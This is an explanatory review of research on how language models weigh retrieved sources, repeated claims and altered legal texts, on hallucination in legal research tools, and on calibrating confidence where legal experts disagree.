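The test of truth is ambiguous because the examples in the prompt fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true". A model that fails may have learned the right answer but picked up the wrong pattern from the examples. But legal questions can create the same ambiguity. After a few ordinary questions whose answers match common sense, a model might confirm the plausible myth that undercover police must identify themselves, or wrongly say that a slightly careless cyclist in Maryland can still recover damages.

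Later training may not remove such differences. Wen and colleagues gave two intermediate versions of OLMo 3 the same further training in mathematics. The version that had done better on their tests later answered 36.3% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 29.8% for the other, even though the other had been trained on more text. They did not check whether the first version was also better at rejecting popular myths. A developer could test this by giving several intermediate versions a set of legal misconceptions and surprising but correct rules before choosing which one to develop further.

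## Repeated claims and authoritative sources in retrieved documents

Retrieval can supply a rule that a model never learned in training, but a search for a popular legal claim may return many pages that repeat the claim and only one that could settle it. The model's answer then depends on how it weighs a page's authority against the number of pages that repeat the claim.

### Who made a statement and how often it appears

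Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. The facts were invented, so no model could know the answer from training. Each pair was two tables about the same fictional person, building or other subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, named people or social media users, and asked the models which detail was correct.

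The models had to choose between A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each choice. Their measure of source preference is the change in that probability when the tables gain sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Suppose a model gives the date in table A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any tendency to favour the date itself. Each pair also appeared in both orders, because models may favour an option based on its position.

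All 13 models favoured information with a source over information without one. When both tables had sources, government ranked first overall, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

This ranking is a sensible default for a date of birth but a poor guide to legal authority. It would place China's foreign ministry above an independent scholar on Resolution 2758, although the ministry speaks for one side of the dispute. It also doesn't distinguish a court's judgment from its press release, because both come from a public body.

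Repetition reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting social media claim, which they strengthened in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 points |

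All 13 models switched from the government's claim to the social media claim when the table containing the latter appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They kept the government's claim when the social media table appeared once but was shared by two users. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, because only a second user could be an independent source.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the extra user's effect. Adding a second name to a single table moved the models by 6.2 points. When the table already appeared twice, attributing the copies to two users instead of one added only 3.9 points. Most of the shift therefore came from the repeated text. This is repetition bias, the tendency to favour a statement because it appears more than once, even from a single source. People have a similar bias, called the illusory truth effect.

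### Training a model to discount copies

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the bias but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking.

They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Their method is a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). Here the teacher was the original Gemma, which stayed fixed, and the student was a copy with a small set of adjustable parameters. For each pair of tables, the training minimised

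$$\text{loss} = 0.2\, D(T_{\text{once}} \,\|\, S_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\, D(T_{\text{once}} \,\|\, S_{\text{repeated}})$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the subscripts show whether each table appeared once or one of them was repeated. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first part preserves the model's ordinary source preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because of a copy.

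Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer 70% when each table appears once. The student does the same, but drops to 40% when the social media table appears twice. The first part of the loss is zero. The divergence in the second part is

$$0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.6} \approx 0.18$$

so the total loss is about 0.15, and training pushes the student's 40% back towards 70%.

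The researchers trained the student model on conflicts between newspapers and named people, then tested it on government and social media sources it had not seen. They combined the training with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government table competed with a repeated, unsourced table, the shift caused by repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the shift fell by 78.3%.

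The student learns to keep the teacher's preferences when claims are repeated, whether or not those preferences are right. It may also learn to discount repetition too much. After training, two tables from different users had an effect closer to that of one table naming both users. This is correct if one user copied the other but wrong if they reached the same answer independently, and the tables didn't show which had happened.

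Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, where the copies were identical. Law firms paraphrase, so their copies are harder to find. The researchers also used equally plausible facts, required the model to choose without reasoning, and tried the training on only one small model. Whether the training would work on real legal documents is unknown.

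### Recognising a bad source and still using it

A model may use a source even when it can identify that source as unreliable. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. They used GPT-4o to write the documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site, and labelled the source of each with a web address or as unknown. They prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

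The table gives the range of error rates across different sources for three of the models.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only relevant source is unreliable | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Follow the better of two conflicting sources | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Keep the worse source out of a summary | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

Reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were generally better at choosing between conflicting sources. But even o3 almost always repeated an unreliable source's claims when no other document contradicted them. This is a real risk for someone asking about an obscure local rule, because a search may find only a blog post.

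All the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a warning to use a fan fiction page with caution, yet its summary named a grant programme that appeared only on that page. Ahdritz and Kleiman think part of the problem is that models learn from text without labels showing where it came from.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The invented documents may also have made the test easier, because a rambling conspiracy post is easy to tell from an encyclopedia entry by its style. When Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting facts into pairs of real news articles, GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the comparable invented documents. Legal sources can be harder still to tell apart by style, since a law firm's note may look as professional as an official summary.

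### Conflicts in real search results

Real search results conflict for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of about nine Google results each. Trained annotators read the results and sorted the questions into five types.

| What the results contain | Right response | Questions |
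|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly | 161 |
| Different answers that can all be true | Combine them | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Give the latest answer | 62 |
| Misinformation | Ignore the false source | 5 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately to 59% to 68% of the questions, even though the retrieved pages supported at least 90% of the factual sentences in their answers. A model can therefore cite its sources accurately and still misrepresent the state of a dispute.

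Conflicting opinions were the hardest to handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, got only 36% of these cases right. Its typical mistake was to present only one view or strongly favour one. When the sources agreed or some were merely out of date, its mistakes were often needless hedges.

Asking Gemini to identify the type of conflict before answering raised its score on conflicting opinions to 73%, and giving it the correct type raised the score to 88%. A good answer therefore depends partly on identifying the type correctly, which the best model did only 65% of the time.

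Legal questions need at least one more type, for rules that are settled but criticised. A model would create false balance if it classified the holding and dissents in *Trump v. Barbara* as conflicting opinions and described them neutrally.

Another approach is to measure the conflict before the model writes anything. In *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), a small model extracts the claim in each retrieved passage and merges claims that differ only in wording. It then divides each passage's weight between the claims it supports and an unresolved share. If 80% of one passage's weight goes to "yes" and 80% of another's goes to "no", the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the system can add all of this to the unresolved share. The system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer, depending on the size of that share.

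On a set of ambiguous questions, this method gave false answers an estimated 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a rival system. The share of conflicts it resolved correctly rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. But the method counts each passage as separate evidence, so ten paraphrases of one press release would outweigh a single judgment.

### Error rates in commercial legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools can avoid many unreliable pages by searching their own databases of cases, statutes and commentary. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three such tools on 202 questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Hallucination rates still ranged from 17% to 33%.

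Researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and each hallucinated on just over one question in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, tested that May, hallucinated on one in three. The researchers chose difficult questions, including some about overruled cases and disagreements between courts, so these rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in everyday use.

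Overruled or otherwise inapplicable sources contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. In another answer, it described a standard for employment claims as unsettled in one federal appeals court, although the latest controlling decision had settled it and the opposing cases were older lower-court rulings. The tool had retrieved real judgments but created a false balance by failing to rank them.

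Westlaw sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then removed any citation that its database flagged as bad law. If so, removing the citation also removed the warning the reader needed. Showing the case with its flag would have been safer.

These figures do not cover the companies' current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not include Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Both companies also disputed the results. But newer tools still make mistakes. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The cases in the brief were real, so checking that they existed would not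 have caught the problem.

There is some evidence on newer products, though not on those two. Vals AI tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT in July 2025. The three specialist tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, but the specialist tools averaged six points higher for the quality of their sources. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used a reasoning model without retrieval did better analysis but introduced false material. Retrieval seems to reduce invented law, but a tool can still misread or misrank what it finds.

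### Too much trust in an official text

A model that always followed the most official-looking document would have a different weakness. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered them without documents, then with the genuine texts, and finally with versions in which the researchers had subtly changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relation between provisions. The prompt allowed models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

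| Model | No documents | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

With the altered texts, Gemini scored much lower than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, even though it could answer most of the questions from memory. It evidently relied on the false details and chose the wrong option.

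Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, and that the problem is worst in law. Their results only weakly support both claims. The larger version of GPT-OSS has six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but the two scored almost the same on altered texts. Four of the seven models in the study did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones.

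A model is also often right to defer to a retrieved text. If it rejected every text that contradicted its training, it would miss later rulings, such as the 2025 judgment on the EU right to explanation. It is safer to compare the text with the copy on the court's or legislature's own website, which would catch an altered statute without causing the model to reject a new one.

### Five law-firm notes against one judgment

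A hypothetical example shows how an assistant could combine these checks. Suppose a state appeal court rules in 2025 that a traffic statute covers electric scooters only if they can exceed 20 miles per hour. The court's press release shortens this to "statute covers electric scooters", and five law firms publish notes paraphrasing it. A user whose scooter has a top speed of 15 miles per hour asks whether the statute applies, and the assistant's search returns the five notes and the judgment.

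**Grouping by origin** means treating the five notes as one source. The assistant can look for links to the press release, shared phrases and especially whether the notes all omit the speed limit. The effect is easy to calculate with the method from *EvidentialRAG*, assuming each document gives 80% of its weight to one answer and the system adds all conflict to the unresolved share.

| Documents counted | Scooter covered | Scooter not covered | Unresolved |
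|---|---|---|---|
| Five notes and the judgment | 20% | 0.03% | 80% |
| One group of notes and the judgment | 16% | 16% | 68% |

Without grouping, the system would detect a conflict but still favour the notes by nearly 800 to 1. Grouping reduces this to a tie, which is an improvement but gives the scooter's owner no answer. Software that groups by wording can also discard an independent reading, for example if a sixth lawyer read the whole judgment but quoted the same sentence as the press release.

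**Ranking by authority** breaks the tie. The judgment decides what the statute means, while the notes and press release only describe it, so the assistant answers that the statute does not cover this scooter. But the assistant must rank documents by their legal role, because a ranking by publisher could place the court's press release level with its judgment. It must also find the holding within the judgment, where the judges may have spent several pages on the losing side's argument that the statute covers every scooter. Magesh and colleagues found tools that confused a party's argument with the court's decision. A judgment from another state would not settle the question.

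**Checking for later rulings** can change the answer again. Suppose that in March 2026 the state's supreme court reverses the appeal court and holds that the statute covers all electric scooters. An assistant that stopped at the appeal court's judgment would now be wrong about this scooter, and the five notes would be right, although their writers misdescribed the law at the time.

But the newest ruling does not always prevail. If a trial court in the same state had disagreed with the appeal court in 2026, the appeal court's reading would still have been the law. A search can also miss a recent decision, so an assistant that finds none should not promise that the law is unchanged.

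After all three checks, the assistant could answer:

> Yes, the statute applies to your scooter. The state supreme court ruled in March 2026 that it covers all electric scooters, whatever their top speed. In 2025 an appeal court had exempted scooters that can't exceed 20 miles per hour, so pages that mention this exemption are out of date.

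## Model confidence where legal experts disagree

In the scooter example, the assistant could answer firmly because the state supreme court had ruled. Suppose instead that no appeals court has ruled, two trial judges have read the statute in opposite ways, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the statute covers the scooter. The uncertainty may come from gaps in the assistant's legal information or from the law being unsettled, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

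A scooter owner who asks about a disputed law needs to know whether the assistant is unsure because it lacks information or because the law is unsettled. A better search or a lawyer can supply missing information, but more research won't settle an open legal question, and the owner must then decide whether to risk a fine. A more useful assistant would give two estimates, such as 95% confidence that no binding ruling exists and a 60% chance that the broad reading would win if a court decided.

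### Expected calibration error

A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

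Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the band that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on French judgments. French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. For example, Article 2274 presumes good faith, and one court applied it by writing that a growing rent debt did not in itself prove the debtor's bad faith. Floro and colleagues paired each of 1,015 passages from trial-court decisions with an article it might apply. Two legally trained annotators then judged whether each passage did apply its article.

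The annotators disagreed about 339 pairs, or 33%. A third annotator settled those pairs and chose "no" for 93% of them. Floro and colleagues trained classifiers on the final labels, and their best system, which combined four language models, was right 77% of the time. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

The table compares the system's probability of "yes" with the share of pairs whose final label was "yes". It merges the original eight bands into four, which doesn't change the ECE of either group.

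| Probability of "yes" | Agreed pairs | Average probability | Really "yes" | Disputed pairs | Average probability | Really "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 241 | 17% | 30% | 171 | 18% | 4% |
| 30–50% | 108 | 39% | 60% | 76 | 41% | 4% |
| 50–70% | 111 | 62% | 73% | 44 | 58% | 9% |
| 70–90% | 215 | 81% | 96% | 48 | 81% | 25% |

For the disputed pairs, the weighted average of the gaps is

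$$\frac{171 \times 0.14 + 76 \times 0.37 + 44 \times 0.49 + 48 \times 0.56}{339} \approx 0.30$$

The same sum for the agreed pairs gives 0.15, so the system looks twice as badly calibrated where the annotators disagreed. But its probabilities were too low for the agreed pairs and too high for the disputed ones, so the errors nearly cancel when the two groups are combined, leaving an ECE below 0.05. The system was well calibrated overall but took too little account of whether a passage would divide experts. When it gave a probability of about 81%, the chance of "yes" was 96% for the agreed pairs and 25% for the disputed ones.

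The system's false positives, the pairs it wrongly labelled "yes", show a similar pattern. Disputed pairs made up 33% of the data but 45 of the 66 false positives (68%). This comparison exaggerates the effect, because only pairs whose right answer is "no" can produce false positives, and most of those were disputed. Among those pairs, the system wrongly chose "yes" for 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the agreed ones. Seven of the nine individual classifiers also did significantly worse on the disputed ones.

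The paper's title still goes too far. Counting both kinds of error, the system was right on 83% of the disputed pairs and only 73% of the agreed ones. But always answering "no" would have been right on 93% of the disputed pairs, so the 83% isn't evidence of skill on hard cases either. The pairs were also unusually difficult. Floro and colleagues kept only those that OpenAI's o3 had labelled "yes", so o3 had mislabelled every pair whose correct answer was "no".

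All these figures depend on the third annotator. If that person had decided every disputed pair the other way, 93% of those pairs would have been labeled "yes" and the same probabilities would have been far too low. Calculating ECE requires a right answer for every question, and an open legal question doesn't have one yet.

Disagreement between annotators is also an imperfect sign of unsettled law. In 43% of the disputed pairs, the third annotator decided that the passage only stated facts or repeated a party's argument, so one of the first two may have misread it.

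### When models can answer "hard to say"

The French classifiers could only choose "yes" or "no". *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let ten newer models express doubt. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each question offered two opposing views and "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

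All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when the three annotators gave three different answers.

This does not contradict the French result. Zheng and colleagues tested much stronger models and recorded their choices rather than their probabilities. A model could answer "hard to say" at the right times and still be overconfident whenever it picked a side.

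The result also does not prove that the models detect a dispute. "Hard to say" also covers opinions that contain no evidence on the question. When three annotators give three different answers, one of them must have chosen "hard to say", so a model that detected only missing evidence might produce the same pattern. Researchers could test this by giving current models the French passages with a third option and checking whether they choose it mainly for the 339 disputed pairs.

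### Confident mistakes about Indian contract law

Chatbot users rarely see a probability, but they can ask how sure the chatbot is. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel tested three chatbots on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, Perplexity, and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp to give a verdict, cite a statute and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

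Their high-confidence error rate is the share of all answers that were wrong and had a rating of at least 9.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Average confidence | Wrong answers rated 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 | 31.7% |

Meta AI gave every one of its wrong answers a 9 or 10, so its ratings would have warned nobody.

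Two of the mistakes show why a single error rate isn't enough. In one scenario, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal after the seller broke the contract. Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period, but the statute requires at least 30 days. This rule is settled, and looking up the statute would have corrected the error.

Another scenario concerned whether a 2018 amendment applies to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which reopened the question. Meta AI answered as if the law were settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The correct answer was that the law was uncertain.

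The prompt made this mistake more likely because it instructed the assistants to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have raised the ratings. A fairer test would have allowed "unsettled" as a verdict.

John and colleagues suspect that the assistants repeat older law because their training text contains so many judgments from before the amendment. That would fit the frequency effects in Krestnikov's experiments, but the evidence is slight. Each assistant got only one fewer answer right on the ten scenarios about the amendment and related law than on the previous ten, which covered damages and contract terms.

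### Scoring a model on open questions

When a legal question has no agreed right answer, researchers can ask the model how likely a court is to rule each way, wait for the ruling, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) as usual. This tests how well the model predicts what judges will do, which can depend on who sits on the court as well as on the arguments.

Testing models on past cases is faster than waiting for new rulings, but the models may remember the outcomes. Zheng and colleagues gave their models the facts and central question of 110 Supreme Court cases that had divided the justices. The models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time, even without any information about the judge whose answer they were supposed to predict. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 57%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the outcomes.

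Disguising the cases gives a very different result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals rulings in which one judge dissented. They used o1 to change the names and summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side. GPT-4o picked the winning side in 54% of cases, Claude 3.5 in 53% and Gemini 1.5 in 46%. These models are older than the ones Zheng and colleagues tested, and short summaries leave out useful details, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the safest forecasting test uses cases decided after the model's training text ends.

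The other substitute is the spread of expert opinion. If 60 of 100 specialists would choose the broad reading of the scooter statute, a well-calibrated model should give that reading a probability of about 60%. Small panels measure the spread badly. With a true split of 60 to 40, three specialists chosen at random would all agree 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$), which would make the question look settled.

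For some legal questions, the relevant disagreement is among ordinary people, because US judges often read a word in a contract or statute as an ordinary speaker would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with the answers that more than 1,300 Americans had given about 138 insurance disputes, with an average of 30 people per dispute.

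GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the simplest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. With a cut-off fitted to the human data, it matched the majority in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Its answers could still differ widely from people's. In one scenario, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and she claimed under her cover for "escape of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

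The models' judgments also changed with the wording of the question. Purushothama and colleagues worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, and only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment for every wording. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgments were unanimous only 33% of the time.

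Newer models have superseded all 15, the oldest of which was GPT-2. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues with GPT-5, which has also been superseded. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers across wordings, but they still did not correlate well with people's answers. A model can therefore become more consistent without getting better at predicting how people read a contract.

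### One reading or several

One of those ordinary-meaning questions came up in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it included the trampoline, and discussed the answers in his opinion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the case to illustrate the problem of ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings and bypasses the debate through which people would normally choose between them.

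The dispute was about whether "landscaping" in the policy meant improving how land looks, maintaining plants or altering the ground. A model that simply answers "yes" hides the choice between these meanings. A judge who makes that choice has to publish reasons, and the losing side can appeal the decision and later courts can distinguish it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable model, because asking it for the answer assumes that there is only one.

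One reply is that people need an answer they can use. A court must rule for one side, and a contractor must decide whether to take the job. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. Supporters of using models in court add that the models are cheaper and more consistent than judges who pick among dictionaries. Listing alternative readings for every term would also create false balance where the law is settled.

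An answer can meet both demands by giving the most likely reading and the strongest alternative, as the sample answer on directors' duties did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a control that switches between a best guess and a list of alternatives, but someone who doesn't know that a term is disputed has no reason to use the control. An assistant should mention the alternative without being asked whenever it would change what the person should do. Before digging, for example, the contractor could ask the insurer to confirm in writing that trampolines are covered.

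### Asking again and asking other models

Developers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Repeating the question to the frequency-matching model from the scooter example would give them a more precise estimate of how often each reading appears in the training text, but no evidence about what the statute means.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model all 500 of their questions 20 times, with identical wording. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. Claude 3.5 still changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature they could not lower, did so on 14 of 50 questions. Newer models have superseded all four.

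A model's consistent answer to a legal question doesn't show that the law is settled. Claude 3.5 was tested on 500 questions that had each divided a panel of judges, and it gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly 90% of them. A legal expert also compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently, as judges do in close cases.

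Repeated sampling is better at revealing gaps in a model's knowledge when a question has many possible answers. If a model gives five different dates for a ruling in five runs, it evidently lacks reliable information about the date. On a yes-or-no question, a knowledge gap and a real dispute can produce the same even split, so the reasons given in each run are more informative than the count of answers. The split suggests a close question if the runs weigh the same rule differently, and a knowledge gap if they rely on different rules.

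Polling several models can also help to find ambiguous questions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as

$$2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of models that answered "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies on which the students agreed most, it averaged 0.075 for texts that the students classified unanimously and 0.250 for texts that divided them. A score of 0.250 is roughly what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce. The other seven studies showed a similar difference.

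Some of this ambiguity came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for one study, the students agreed more with each other and with most of the newer models. Disagreement among polled models may therefore reflect an unclear question rather than unsettled law.

Agreement between models can help with ranking. When Floro and colleagues combined the votes of four models with measures of textual similarity, 76% of the 200 highest-ranked pairs were real applications of the article, compared with 44% of all pairs. But agreement is much weaker evidence about who is right in a legal dispute. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each matched the appeals courts only slightly more than half the time. They agreed with each other on 79% of the answers, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

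Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that the models had similar training. In either case, the second model's answer added little to the first, as with one of Goldman's reflectors. Ten models trained on the same web pages could all repeat the 80% reoffending figure, which would make it look better supported than a single answer would. It would be more useful to ask one model for its source and read that source.

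## Training models to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones

Prompts only partly solve the problem of bad sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models often used documents they were prompted to ignore, and Schuster and colleagues had to retrain a model before it largely stopped counting copies as extra evidence. Researchers have also tried labelling the training text, fine-tuning models on accurate legal answers and penalising confident errors. Only one of the experiments below was designed to test legal answers.

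### Web addresses in the training text

Collections of web pages usually record each page's address, but developers normally train models on the text alone. Training then treats a statute on a legislature's website and a blog post that misquotes it as the same kind of text. The style of the text still gives clues to its source, but these are easily lost, for example when someone pastes a paragraph from a law firm's note into a forum.

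Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the addresses back. Their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its website's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The model learns to predict the document but not the address.
2. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses, so the model gets used to working without them.

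The second stage is essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten general benchmarks when the questions came without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for MeCo.

Those models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7% average, so MeCo used a third less data. It also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, and about half of the one-point gain came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common myths, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the test has only about 800 questions, so the rise could be chance.

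MeCo was meant to make training more efficient, not to teach models which sources to trust, let alone which ones have legal authority. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string that stayed the same for each site, the average was still 56.7%. The result therefore didn't depend on what the addresses meant, only on which documents shared one. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learned that some groups of documents were more useful than others or simply organised the text better.

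Including a web address in the prompt can also steer a trained model. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses, including "factquizmaster.com", worked too. This suggests that the model uses the address to predict what kind of text will follow, so an official-looking address could make an answer sound as if it came from a court without making it correct.

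Later studies disagree about which labels help besides web addresses. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but quality scores and topic labels made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that such labels can speed up training if they are detailed enough. Labeling sources only as "official" or "unofficial" might therefore add little.

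A web address also shows where a page appeared, not who wrote it. Most of the Chinese state-written text that Waight and colleagues found was on sites other than the state's own, so labeling pages by address would not have shown its origin.

### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Training a model on labelled text can make it worse at recognising unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an artificial language. Its sentences came from 32 grammars that differed in their rules at each of five levels. Five labels in front of a sentence fully identified its grammar.

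The researchers trained one model without labels and others with some or all of the five labels, which they hid in half of the training sentences. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
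| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To continue a sentence, a model must work out which grammar it belongs to and then apply that grammar. If $g$ stands for the grammar, the probability of a continuation is

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_g P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}, g)\; P(g \mid \text{prompt})$$

Labels make the first factor easier to learn because the model can see which grammar applies. But they also give it less practice at the second, identifying the grammar from the text. Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed the explanation by examining the models' internal numbers. In models trained with three or five labels, these numbers contained almost no information after five tokens about which grammar was in use.

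The score of zero exaggerates the likely harm in ordinary language, because a single mistake anywhere in a sentence counted as failure, and even the model without labels scored zero when its prompt was one token long. But Gao and colleagues' main tests could easily have missed the problem, because the five worked examples in each prompt made it long.

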